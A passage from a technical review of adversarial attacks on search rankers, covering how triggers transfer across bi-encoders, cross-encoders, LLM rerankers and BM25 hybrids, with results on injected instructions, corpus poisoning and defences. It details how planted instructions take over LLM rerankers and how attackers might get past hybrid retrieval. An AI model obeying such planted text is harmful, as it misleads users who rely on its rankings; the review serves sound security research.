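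The empirical check is also modest. Li and colleagues took cases in which the attack had worked on the surrogate, by a looser standard than the theorem's, and counted how often similarity to the query also fell on the target. It did in 58.9% to 80.0% of cases, depending on the collection, but the drop was seldom large, reaching at least 0.05 in only 0.9% to 7.6%. There is again no comparison with random tokens.

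### From hiding to promotion

If the edited document belonged to the query's topic, a precise retriever would place it closer to the query than most texts on other topics. But moving the document's vector into that topic's cluster in the surrogate model doesn't change what the document is about, so a precise retriever need not place it near the query.

Promotion is also harder for a geometric reason. A trigger can hide a document by moving its vector almost anywhere away from the topic, so a hiding attack transfers if the vector moves away on both models. To promote a document, the trigger must move the vector into a particular region on both models, and the document must still outrank the other texts on the topic to reach the top. Consistent with this explanation, changing the number of added tokens made little difference to Li and colleagues' hiding attack, while Phantom's passages needed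 about 128 tokens. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

Li and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a reversed attack to help with queries unrelated to the document, but not to lift a relevant document above its rivals. In a small test, they picked a random document from the economics collection and reversed the search to promote it for every query. Recall at 50 rose from 0.00227 to 0.00601, which means the document appeared in the top 50 for about six queries in a thousand, up from two. The collection has only 103 queries, so these figures must be averages over several models or runs. Recall more than doubled, but the increase is too small to be of practical use to an attacker.

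### Between cross-encoders and bi-encoders

Few tests cross between cross-encoders and bi-encoders. The best evidence on transfer from cross-encoder to bi-encoder comes from *Led to Mislead*, where triggers were less effective on Qwen3-Embedding than on MiniLM. The drop was steeper for gradient-found strings than for sentences full of query-related terms.

In the opposite direction, Wei and colleagues tested documents that had fooled coCondenser on PROP, a cross-encoder. They report that a noticeable fraction stayed high in the list. Among the easy documents, 13.5% were in the top tenth of PROP's list of 100, compared with the 10% expected from a random order. Their average rank was 63.5, below the middle of the list, and the hard documents averaged 89.7. PROP evidently ranked most of the documents low.

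The edits may still have transferred. The paper gives no ranks for the original documents on PROP, and a document at rank 63 might have been at rank 100 without the edit. Scoring the unedited documents with the same reranker would show whether the edits improved their ranks.

None of these studies tests whether a universal trigger found by search on a cross-encoder also works on a bi-encoder, or the reverse. Parry and colleagues' results for TAS-B and ColBERT come closest, but they chose their trigger words by hand and used the best setting for each model. Transfer to bi-encoders would be easy to test with the five-word trigger that Wang and colleagues published for BERT. A tester could add it to a few thousand MS MARCO passages, encode each passage once per bi-encoder, and compare the exact ranks with those after adding random words instead.

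## Testing LLM rerankers

A trigger added to a document becomes part of an LLM reranker's prompt, so the model may follow it as an instruction. Of the three kinds of added text researchers have tested on LLM rerankers, instructions addressed to the model have had the largest effects, often moving the document to first place in over 90% of trials. Ordinary text that repeats the query or praises the document has had mixed results. Strings found by gradient search moved products in the rankings of several small open models, but had little or no effect on GPT-5.1 or, in a different study, on Qwen3-8B. Most of those strings were found on other LLMs. No published study appears to test a trigger found on monoBERT, unchanged, on an LLM reranker.

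### Why the ranking format matters

A pointwise reranker reads one document at a time, so a tester can treat it much like monoT5. Pairwise rerankers choose the better of two documents, setwise rerankers pick the best of a small set, and listwise rerankers order a whole list. Prompts for the last three types contain competing documents, so a trigger's effect also depends on those documents and their order.

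Input order matters because LLMs tend to favour some positions. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* that earlier tests of two gradient-based methods always put the attacked product last in the list. They shuffled the products instead and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

Write $r_{C,\pi}(d)$ for the rank of document $d$ when it appears with neighbours $C$ in input order $\pi$, and $d'$ for the same document with the trigger. The gain to report is

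$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{C,\pi}\big[\,r_{C,\pi}(d) - r_{C,\pi}(d')\,\big]$$

Each comparison uses the same neighbouring documents in the same order before and after the edit, and the average covers several sets of neighbours and several orders. Ranking the unedited list twice also helps. If the model samples its answers, the two rankings will differ, and the difference shows how far documents move without an edit.

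Many listwise rerankers can't take 100 documents at once, so they work through overlapping windows from the bottom of the list to the top. To reach the top, a document that starts near the bottom has to rank highly in several prompts in a row, against new documents each time. A test on a single list of ten doesn't show whether a trigger phrase can promote a document through successive windows.

### The same injected text on three classes of model

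*Illusions of Relevance* covers five embedding models (BGE-base, BGE-large, two versions of E5, and Arctic-base), four rerankers (MiniLM, two sizes of monoT5, and RankT5) and two LLM judges (Llama-3.1-8B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o). A judge gives each passage a relevance score from 0 to 3, so it works like a pointwise reranker. The study includes no pairwise or listwise rerankers.

The researchers inserted the full query or its key terms into random passages, and random sentences into relevant passages. The table shows success rates for insertions at the start of the passage. An insertion succeeds if an embedding model or reranker ranks the passage in the top five, or if a judge scores it at least 2.

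| Inserted text | Embedding models | Rerankers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query once, random passage | 0.0–18.4% | 8.5–36.9% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Query three times, random passage | 34.0–46.8% | 42.5–61.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Key terms three times, random passage | 13.2–31.8% | 31.8–42.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| One random sentence, relevant passage | 33.2–66.4% | 42.1–74.4% | 97.9% | 59.5% |

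Pasting the query into a passage often worked on the embedding models and rerankers but almost never on the judges. But the judges did worse with some other queries. On SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.3% of random passages 2 or higher when the claim was pasted in. This is perhaps less surprising, since these passages do say something about the claim.

Adding the query also helped passages that were already fairly relevant. When the researchers put it in front of passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, the score rose to 3 for 46.0% of them and fell for about 6%. Tests on random passages therefore understate what someone with a fairly relevant page could gain. But the study doesn't report how many of those scores would have changed if the researchers had added a different sentence, or if GPT-4o had scored the same text twice.

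Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table measures whether a model still scores a passage highly after a random sentence is added. The passage was the model's own top-scoring choice before the edit, and GPT-4o's 97.9% means that it kept scoring the passage highly. That matters to anyone worried about adverts hidden in good passages, but it isn't evidence that such sentences promote anything.

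The rates for embedding models and rerankers are also only roughly comparable. The embedding models ranked each passage against the whole collection, while the rerankers ranked it against BM25's top 100, so the rerankers' higher rates may partly reflect weaker competition.

The study also checks whether the same passages succeeded on BGE-large, monoT5-large and GPT-4o. Many passages with injected queries or key terms came first on both BGE-large and monoT5-large, but very few got a 3 from GPT-4o. A claim of transfer needs more overlap than would occur by chance. If half of all passages succeeded on each of two unrelated models, for example, a quarter would succeed on both.

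### What the defences cost

The researchers tried three defences against their own insertions. The first was a classifier that filters out altered passages. It missed less than 1% of the MS MARCO passages with random sentences inserted, but it also flagged 1.16% of the unaltered collection, or about 100,000 passages. On a collection about COVID-19, it missed 8.9% of the altered passages. A version trained on hateful sentences missed about a quarter of the MS MARCO passages with random sentences and wrongly flagged 12.6% of a collection of financial posts.

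Retraining BGE-base to push altered passages away from the query had a different drawback, which was worse search on the financial posts. On the 2019 TREC queries, it cut the share of passages with injected queries that ranked first from 9.0% to 0.1%, and ordinary search quality held up. On the financial posts, nDCG@10 dropped from 0.41 to 0.26. Retraining without the altered passages gave 0.40, so the defence caused nearly all of the loss.

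The third defence was a more cautious prompt for GPT-4o. On the 2019 queries, it cut the share of passages scoring 3 despite containing random sentences from 34.6% to 8.4%, but 85.4% still scored at least 2. GPT-4o's average error against human labels rose from 0.56 to 0.64 points. None of these defences was tested in the study against strings found using gradients or against injected instructions.

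### Instructions addressed to the model

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of handwritten instruction. One replaces the ranking task with another whose answer is the document being promoted. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance to favour that document. Both are universal triggers because neither depends on the query. They have no source ranker because no search was used to find them.

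Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and added more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. In each trial, they gave the model two documents (pairwise) or four (setwise and listwise). They added the instruction to a document that the model hadn't chosen, and counted a success if the model then chose that document or put it first. The table gives their results on the 2019 TREC queries with the instruction at the end of the document. Llama-3.3 dates from 2024, and Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025.

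| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
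| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid lists |

The ranking format can matter as much as the model. Redefining relevance worked on Qwen3-8B in 8% of pairwise trials, 38% of listwise trials and 84% of setwise trials, so testing only the pairwise format would have made the model look fairly safe.

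Both papers conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. The Gemma-3 results fit this pattern reasonably well, but the Qwen3 results are much less regular. In pairwise trials with the new criterion, the attack success rate was 75.3% on the 0.6B model, 3.3% on the 1.7B model and 98.2% on the 14B model. Success rates were also low on Gemma-3-1B, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the model ranked documents worse than BM25 even without an attack.

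Flan-T5 stands out more clearly. Like monoT5, it has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions helps it resist instructions near the end. But Flan-T5 couldn't produce a valid list when asked, so it may be worse at following instructions of this kind, whoever writes them. Its results also don't show that monoT5 is resistant, because the strings that affected monoT5 looked like labels from its own prompt, and this study didn't test such strings.

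The position of the inserted text affected LLM rerankers differently from monoT5. On Qwen3-32B, an instruction redefining relevance worked in 95.4% of pairwise trials when placed at the end of the document and 57.9% when placed at the start. In a separate test of full rankings, instructions at the end damaged the rankings more on 14 of 15 models.

The setwise rate for the same instruction and model, Qwen3-8B, was 61.7% in the original study and 83.8% in the reproduction, perhaps because the software differed. A 20-point gap between small models in separate studies may therefore mean little.

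Both studies also leave out trials with invalid output. In the reproduction, the task-replacing instruction put the document first in 54.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's valid lists. Only 2,919 of 4,096 trials produced a valid list, so the rate over all trials was 39%. Qian and colleagues' original instruction for this format contained an error, which the reproduction corrected. A tester should report invalid outputs separately, because an attacker gains nothing from an invalid list.

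There is also no control using neutral text of the same length. The attacked document always starts as one the model didn't choose, so any instability in the model's answers counts as a success, and a control would show how often that happens. Instability can't explain success rates near 100%, but it might explain most of Flan-T5's.

### One attacked document or many

To test full rankings, Yin and colleagues used the setwise format to rerank BM25's top 100 documents, after inserting the instruction into every non-relevant one. Across the 12 decoder-only models that beat BM25 without an attack, average nDCG@10 fell from 0.69 to 0.23, well below BM25's 0.51. The drop is severe, but the paper acknowledges that the situation is unlikely, because a site owner controls only a few pages and doesn't know which candidates are irrelevant. The test also doesn't show how far a single attacked document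 would rise on its own, because so many were competing.

The same group tested single documents in a later study. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, used product descriptions from Amazon and a Qwen3-8B listwise reranker that ordered ten products at a time. They edited the product that the reranker had placed last. With the candidates held fixed, these were the average ranks afterwards:

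| Added text | Average rank, starting from 10th |
|---|---|
| Instruction that redefines relevance | 3.5–4.2 |
| Text written and revised by a language model | 3.9–4.6 |
| Strings found by gradient search | 9.2–9.4 |

The ranges cover different candidate lists and methods. The language model revised its text using the target system's output, so its success isn't transfer. The weak result for gradient search is more surprising, because the search had access to Qwen3-8B's weights. But gradient search methods are designed to make a model name the product first in a recommendation, and the reranker used a different prompt. If the search used the recommendation prompt, the strings didn't transfer between prompts on the same model.

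A product in last place can't fall, so random strings might do as well.

### From open models to closed ones

RAF, a gradient-based method from Xing and colleagues, did much better in their own tests than in that comparison. It adds up to 30 tokens to a product description, choosing each one to make the model more likely to name the product first while keeping the text readable. They generated the text with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it unchanged on four other listwise rerankers. The table gives the average rank of the attacked cameras, alongside results for StealthRank, an earlier method.

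| Model | StealthRank | RAF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 5.20 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.71 | 3.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.26 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

Xing and colleagues take 5.5 as the average rank without any added text. This is right for lists of ten if each product is the target once, since the ranks from 1 to 10 average 5.5 however the model orders them. With this baseline, RAF's gain on the source is 2.13 places, and the transfer ratios are 94% for Mistral, 74% for DeepSeek, 102% for Vicuna and −12% for GPT-5.1.

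So the text transferred well between small open models but apparently not at all to the closed one. Xing and colleagues describe RAF as remaining partly effective on GPT-5.1, but that is based on its small lead over StealthRank, and both methods' averages are worse than 5.5. They say they don't claim reliable success against closed rerankers.

The baseline needs checking. One of the paper's examples lists a camera at rank 11, so the lists may contain more than ten products, or a product that the model leaves out may count as 11th. Either would raise the baseline, so there could be a small gain on GPT-5.1. Ranking the unedited lists with GPT-5.1 would show the actual baseline.

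The success on open models may owe more to persuasion than to anything specific to Llama. Text generated on Llama-3.1-8B gave cameras a better average rank on Vicuna (3.32) than text generated on Vicuna itself (4.03), which would be surprising if the search had mainly exploited quirks of the source model. One of the paper's examples adds the claim that a book won a major literary prize, which could sway many rankers as well as a human shopper. Fluency alone didn't help, since a version of RAF optimised only for readability left products at an average rank of 5.81 on Llama. A short handwritten claim of quality would be a better control than text that is merely fluent.

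Qian and colleagues' injected instructions worked on another closed model, GPT-4.1-mini, in nearly every trial of some formats, so closed models do not all resist injected text. The two results are hard to compare because they involve different models, tasks and kinds of text, and neither study tested both kinds on the same closed model. The GPT-5.1 version in this test dates from November 2025, and later models need their own tests.

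### From monoBERT to an LLM reranker

The closest evidence is in *Led to Mislead*, where CRAFT's query-specific sentences brought more than 25% of bottom-ranked documents into an LLM reranker's top 50, compared with at most 20.4% for the competing methods. This is only weak evidence of how a universal trigger from monoBERT would perform.

A direct test could begin with an open LLM in the pointwise format. The tester would take several universal triggers that work on monoBERT with held-out queries, add each to the same documents, and record the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" when asked whether the document is relevant. The change in score is

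$$\Delta_x = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q,d\odot x)}{P(\text{no}\mid q,d\odot x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q,d)}{P(\text{no}\mid q,d)}$$

where $d\odot x$ is document $d$ with string $x$ added. A score like this can reveal effects too small to change any rank. Random strings would again serve as a control, and query-specific triggers would need a separate run without their query words.

The listwise test would use the same documents, with one edited document in each list, and repeat the ranking with several neighbour sets and input orders. The tester should average over those orders before calculating the standard error, because shuffles of the same list aren't independent samples. If the averaged rank changes have a standard deviation of 4 places, 400 independent query-document pairs give a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to detect a gain of about half a place.

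Adding the query or a published instruction to a document would check that the setup works. If even the instruction has no effect on a model known to follow it, the system may be cutting off the end of the document. The test should cover at least two model families and two sizes of each, with the exact version and date recorded, since a provider can change the model behind a name.

A trigger that beats the random strings in both formats has transferred. If it beats them only in the pointwise test, it has raised the model's estimate of the document's relevance, but not enough to move the document above the competing ones.

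## Testing pipelines that include BM25

A trigger that raises a document on a neural ranker may fail in a search system that also uses BM25, because only query words raise a document's BM25 score. How much this matters depends on whether BM25 chooses the candidates that a neural ranker then reorders, or the system merges BM25's results with those of a neural retriever.

### What five added words cost

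The BM25 score is a sum over the query words $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length in the collection. The rarity factor $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words found in fewer documents. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$ sets how much document length affects it. Common values are $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$.

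In a passage of average length, 56 words, a query word that occurs twice has a weight of 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.375 before the rarity factor. Adding five words that aren't in the query brings the length to 61 and lowers the weight by 2.4%, to 4.4 / 3.280, or about 1.341. The weight of a query word that occurs only once drops by 3.5%, from 1 to 0.965. If the average length were 1,100 words, adding the same five words to a document of that length would lower 1.375 only to 1.373.

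Adding a single word from the query more than makes up for this. If one of the five added words is the query word already in the passage, that word's weight rises to 1.542. If it is a query word the passage lacked, it contributes 0.965 times its rarity factor instead of nothing.

A small drop in score can still move a passage down many places, since the scores of low-ranked passages tend to be close together. Parry and colleagues found that adding one word lowered a passage by about 22 places on average.

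### When BM25 selects the candidates

The pan passage from the start of this report was 997th of 1,000 candidates because it contained "long" and "take". Suppose each word occurs once, the passage has average length, and its BM25 score is 6.00. The five-word trigger lowers the score to 5.79, so every passage that scores between those two values overtakes it. If even one of those passages comes from outside the list, the three ranked just below the pan passage must also score above 5.79, and the pan passage drops to at least 1,001st and out of the list.

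A tester who reranks the old BM25 list won't notice that the passage is missing from the new one. In the old list, monoBERT moves the passage from 997th to 38th, a gain of 959 places. In the full pipeline, monoBERT never receives the passage, so the passage drops four places if the tester counts a missing document as rank 1,001.

This risk is greatest near the cutoff. A passage that BM25 ranks 200th will normally stay on the list after five words are added, so a fixed list is a reasonable shortcut for it. The risk depends on the passage's BM25 rank, which a test may not report. *Order-Disorder*, for example, chose the passages that the neural target ranked lowest, and BM25 could have ranked some of them high.

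For universal triggers, candidate selection is a much bigger obstacle. If BM25 selects 1,000 of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages for each query, the average passage is a candidate for about one query in 8,800. Real queries cluster around popular subjects, so some passages will be candidates far more often. Even if a trigger worked on monoBERT for every query, it could help its passage only on the few queries for which BM25 had selected that passage.

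A test of whether a trigger can get a document onto the candidate list has to start with documents that aren't on it. Wei and colleagues ran such a test, but their first stage was a dense bi-encoder rather than BM25. The closest result for BM25 comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose passages optimised for Contriever never appeared in BM25's results.

### When the system merges ranks

Some systems run BM25 and a neural retriever separately over the whole collection and combine the two lists. The neural retriever is usually a bi-encoder, because a cross-encoder would be too slow, so a trigger found on monoBERT, a cross-encoder, has to transfer to a bi-encoder before merging matters.

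Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to combine the lists. It ignores the scores and uses each document's rank $r_i(d)$ in list $i$:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the constant 60 reduces the influence of very high ranks. According to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a list that lacks the document adds nothing to the sum.

A document that a trigger moves to first place in the neural list can still finish below one that ranks moderately well in both lists. Suppose BM25 ranks the triggered document 320th. Its merged score is 1/61 + 1/380 = 0.01903, while a document ranked 45th in both lists scores 2/105 = 0.01905 and finishes just ahead.

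If the triggered document is missing from the BM25 list, it scores 1/61, or 0.01639, and any document in the top 61 of both lists outranks it. Ten such documents are enough to keep it out of the merged top ten.

But the protection is weaker if the merged list only supplies candidates to a reranker. To beat the triggered document's score of 1/61, another document must be in the top 61 of at least one list. At most 121 other documents meet that condition, so the triggered document always finishes in the merged top 122. A reranker that takes 200 candidates will therefore receive it, however low BM25 ranks it. With BM25 alone as the first stage, the document would never have reached the reranker.

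Fusion also shrinks moderate gains. Moving from 500th to 440th in the neural list adds only 0.00021 to the merged score, while falling from 10th to 12th on BM25 subtracts 0.00040, nearly twice as much. A trigger with a respectable mean rank improvement on the neural ranker could therefore lower the merged score of a document that already did well on BM25.

### When the system merges scores

The alternative is a weighted sum. Raw scores from the two retrievers are on different scales, so a system may first rescale each to run from 0 to 1 for the query:

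$$s(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

where $\hat v$ is the rescaled neural score, $\hat b$ is the rescaled BM25 score and $\alpha$ is the neural weight.

Consider the same two documents with some invented scores. The triggered one has a BM25 score of 0.2 and the ordinary one 0.5. The raw neural scores run from 60 to 85, with the triggered document at 85 and the ordinary one at 70, which become 1.0 and 0.4. With equal weights, the triggered document wins by 0.60 to 0.45, although it narrowly lost under reciprocal rank fusion. It wins whenever its weighted neural lead exceeds its weighted BM25 deficit:

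$$\alpha\,(1.0-0.4) > (1-\alpha)\,(0.5-0.2)$$

which means whenever $\alpha$ is above one third. At $\alpha=0.3$ it loses, by 0.44 to 0.47.

If a stronger trigger raises the raw neural score to 110, the triggered document's rescaled score is still 1.0, but the range doubles, so the ordinary document's rescaled neural score drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Its total at $\alpha=0.3$ falls to 0.41, and the triggered document now ranks above it. Under reciprocal rank fusion, the extra 25 points would not have changed the ranking.

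Retrievers that use the dot product seem most exposed to this. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that they were more vulnerable than retrievers that use cosine similarity, and that its attack raised their scores by making the document's vector much longer.

Results also depend on how the pipeline scores a document that only one retriever found. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) adds the two retrievers' scores and replaces a missing score with the lowest one in that retriever's list. A triggered document that shares no words with the query then gets the same BM25 score as the last passage BM25 retrieved.

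### The evidence that BM25 protects a hybrid

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a single-author preprint about systems that retrieve documents for a language model to answer from, makes the strongest claim for BM25 as a defence. It used the weighted sum above with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each attack used a gradient-guided search to change up to 15% of the tokens in two documents on a security topic, then planted both. An attack counted as retrieved only if both documents reached the top five.

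On 67,941 posts from a security forum, the neural retriever on its own retrieved 19 of 50 attacks (38%), while the hybrid retrieved none at any of the three weights. The hybrid's true rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the drop from 38% is too large to be chance.

For trigger phrases, though, the measure is too strict, because someone promoting a page needs only one document to reach the top five. With the neural retriever alone, at least one of the two documents did so in 72% of attacks. Thornton doesn't give that figure for the hybrid, so its score of zero may leave out many attacks that would count as successes here.

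These attacks were not designed to target BM25. *RAGuard* (2026) describes BM25's apparent resistance as a limit of the threat model and expects an attacker who faces a hybrid system to write text for both components. Thornton tested this by optimizing text for both vector similarity and overlap with the query's words.

| Search aimed at | Collection | Neural retriever alone | Hybrid, each weight |
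|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity | Security forum, 67,941 documents | 38% (19 of 50) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| Vector similarity | Wikipedia sample, 2,000 documents | 100% (25 of 25) | 100% (25 of 25) |
| Both components | Security forum sample, 2,000 documents | not reported | 100% (25 of 25) |

The joint attack succeeded every time, but it was tested on a collection about 34 times smaller. A document that would rank 170th in the full forum would rank about fifth in such a sample. Attacks aimed only at vector similarity can also get past the same hybrid, as the Wikipedia row shows, at least in a small collection with little competing text about security. So some of the jump from 0% to 100% may come from the sample. Running the original attack on the small forum sample, or the joint attack on the full forum, would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the sample.

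Thornton reports the joint attack's success as 20% to 44% rather than 100% because the study also required the documents to stay out of the results for harmless queries. That requirement makes sense for a hidden attack, but someone promoting a page would welcome the extra appearances, so the relevant figure for promotion is 100%.

The paper recommends an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or lower, but its results don't support this very well. The original attack failed just as often at 0.7, and the hidden version of the joint attack did worst there (20%, against 44% at 0.3). With 25 trials per weight, that difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer more BM25.

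### How much of the query an author needs

An author who knows the query can raise both scores by including its words, but one who doesn't has to guess the topic. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate that guess must be. Their hybrid used reciprocal rank fusion with constant 60 to merge the top 100 results from BM25 and from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses word counts into vectors. For each query, they planted five documents and checked whether at least one reached the top ten.

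On 162 long queries from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, documents with two randomly chosen query words, about a fifth of the query's usable words, succeeded 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate rose to 89.5%. Across all SciFact queries, a single document containing the full query succeeded every time. On the medical collection NFCorpus, documents with two query words succeeded 84.8% of the time, but its queries average only about 2.5 usable words, so two words are often the whole query.

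These results are hard to reconcile with another of Thornton's tests, in which adding keywords failed in all 25 configurations, even when they made up 15% of the document. But Thornton used a very different measure, under which an attack succeeded only if two particular documents ranked in the top five of a much larger collection. Some of the added words were also not from the query.

Wrong guesses barely lower a BM25 score. In the 56-word passage with one matching word, adding one wrong word lowers the matching word's weight by about 0.007, while a correct guess adds about 0.99. If the words are equally rare, a guess raises the score on average when it is right more than about once in 140 times. But an author who needs a place in the top ten for a particular query still has to guess right.

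*GASLITEing the Retrieval* considers an author who knows only the topic of the queries. Optimising for a sample of questions about Harry Potter produced a trigger containing "wizard", "Radcliffe" and "movies". In a test with a fictitious phone brand, ten optimised passages put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of new questions about phones, compared with none for the same advertisement without triggers. These tests used only dense retrievers, and the study reports no BM25 or hybrid results. Topic words like these would also match some queries under BM25, perhaps often enough for the passages to enter a list of 1,000.

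*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared pages built in four ways, again on SciFact. Its hybrid ranker averaged rescaled BM25 and LSA scores. The table gives the share of pages that reached the top ten.

| Page | BM25 | Hybrid | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query words in title and first sentence | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Summary written for the query | 100% | 98.7% | 84.7% |
| Query words in hidden fields | 100% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
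| Copy of a relevant abstract plus an instruction | 76.3% | 68.0% | 59.0% |

BM25 was the easiest component to fool for every type of page. The copied abstracts were relevant to the query but did worst, probably because nobody had added query words to them. A hybrid can therefore be easier to fool with this kind of text than its neural component alone. Both this study and the one by Sung and colleagues used a small collection and LSA, so the rates may not carry over to MS MARCO with a modern bi-encoder. In a separate check by Sung and colleagues, documents containing only the query always reached the top ten on the bi-encoder BGE-small.

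Word matching does little to filter out added text that is already on topic. In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) injected altered news passages into a Chinese question-answering system. Hybrid retrieval was less susceptible than BM25 or a dense retriever to passages that gave only part of the answer, but a hybrid followed by a reranker was more susceptible to passages with changed facts.

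### What the protection costs

As a defense, Sung and colleagues tried a filter that removed any document containing at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity. It stopped all the documents that contained the full query. Ordinary search quality, measured in nDCG@10, fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but it halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, because a good answer to a two-word query often contains both words. Documents with four query words still got through 78.0% of the time on SciFact.

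Zhou and colleagues had better results with a classifier that combined relevance, signs of keyword stuffing and signs of an injected instruction. It cut the share of crafted pages in the hybrid's top ten from 91.6% to 15.1%, with almost no loss of search quality. However, they had trained the classifier on the same four types of page, and a trigger phrase without an instruction would lack one of the signs it uses.

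Adding BM25 can make ordinary results worse. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) studied queries for which a dense retriever alone beats the merged ranking, and found that the signs of such a query differ across collections. On some collections, a large gap between the dense retriever's top result and the rest suggests that BM25 will make a good ranking worse. On TREC-COVID, where BM25 is as strong as the dense retriever, the same gap is associated with failure. Skipping BM25 whenever the gap is large would also be risky because a strong trigger could produce that gap and so disable the component most likely to stop it.

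## Finding out why a trigger transfers or fails

When a trigger fails on BM25, the cause is easy to see in the word counts. Failure on a neural ranker is harder to explain because two published rankers usually differ in several ways. monoBERT and monoT5, for example, differ in pretraining, tokenizer and scoring, and any of these could be why a trigger works on only one of them. Successful transfer is just as hard to explain, since it could come from anything the two rankers share. To find the cause, a tester has to compare rankers that differ in only one respect and then change the trigger itself.

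### Changing one thing at a time

The first comparison should be between two copies of the source ranker trained with different random seeds. If a trigger already loses its effect on the second copy, it depends on accidents of one training run, and differences in architecture aren't needed to explain its failures elsewhere. If it survives, the seed result becomes the baseline for every other change $c$:

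$$\text{loss}_c = T_{\text{seed}} - T_c$$

where $T$ is any measure of transfer to the same target. Subtracting from the target's own baseline matters because some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, using 63 models that sort news stories by topic or film reviews by sentiment. They replaced words with synonyms until one model gave the wrong label, then tried the altered text on the others. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for two attack methods.

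| What differed | News, greedy search | Reviews, greedy search | News, genetic search | Reviews, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, but the losses are far smaller with the genetic search, so their size depends heavily on how the researchers made the text. These models take whole words, single characters or pieces of words as input. BERT's and T5's tokenizers differ much less, so the tokenization result may not carry over to them.

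Transfer also depended on direction. Text that fooled models in the BERT family fooled the LSTMs, an older type of network, 35.7% of the time, while text that fooled the LSTMs fooled the BERT-family models 19.0% of the time. Triggers may therefore transfer from monoBERT to monoT5 at a different rate than from monoT5 to monoBERT.

For rankers, the available comparisons are less tidy:

| What changes | What a loss would point to | Related ranking result |
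|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Agreement between two BERT rankers' top tens, without triggers |
| Fine-tuning data | Habits learnt in fine-tuning | Contriever to Contriever-MS: little transfer |
| Pretrained model | Habits learnt in pretraining | BERT surrogate to ELECTRA: strong transfer |
| Size | Behaviour specific to one size | Four sizes of monoT5: large, irregular differences |
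| Tokenizer | Dependence on exact tokens | ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, which also differ in pretraining |
| Scoring design | Dependence on how query and document meet | ELECTRA and TAS-B, which also differ in training |

The Contriever pair gives the cleanest of these comparisons because the two models differ only in the further training. The ELECTRA result is hard to attribute to any one factor because the source model had learnt from MiniLM's rankings.

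Changing only a ranker's tokenizer is hard, because a pretrained model's word vectors are tied to its vocabulary. Bigdeli and colleagues' results still hint that tokenization affects transfer. They used the same BERT surrogate to attack ELECTRA, which shares BERT's vocabulary, and DistilRoBERTa, which doesn't. Strings from gradient search did about ten points worse on DistilRoBERTa than on ELECTRA, while the more fluent text from the other two methods did equally well on both. This would be expected if odd strings depend on exact tokens. A better test would take one pair of rankers and compare triggers that both tokenizers split in the same places with triggers that they split differently.

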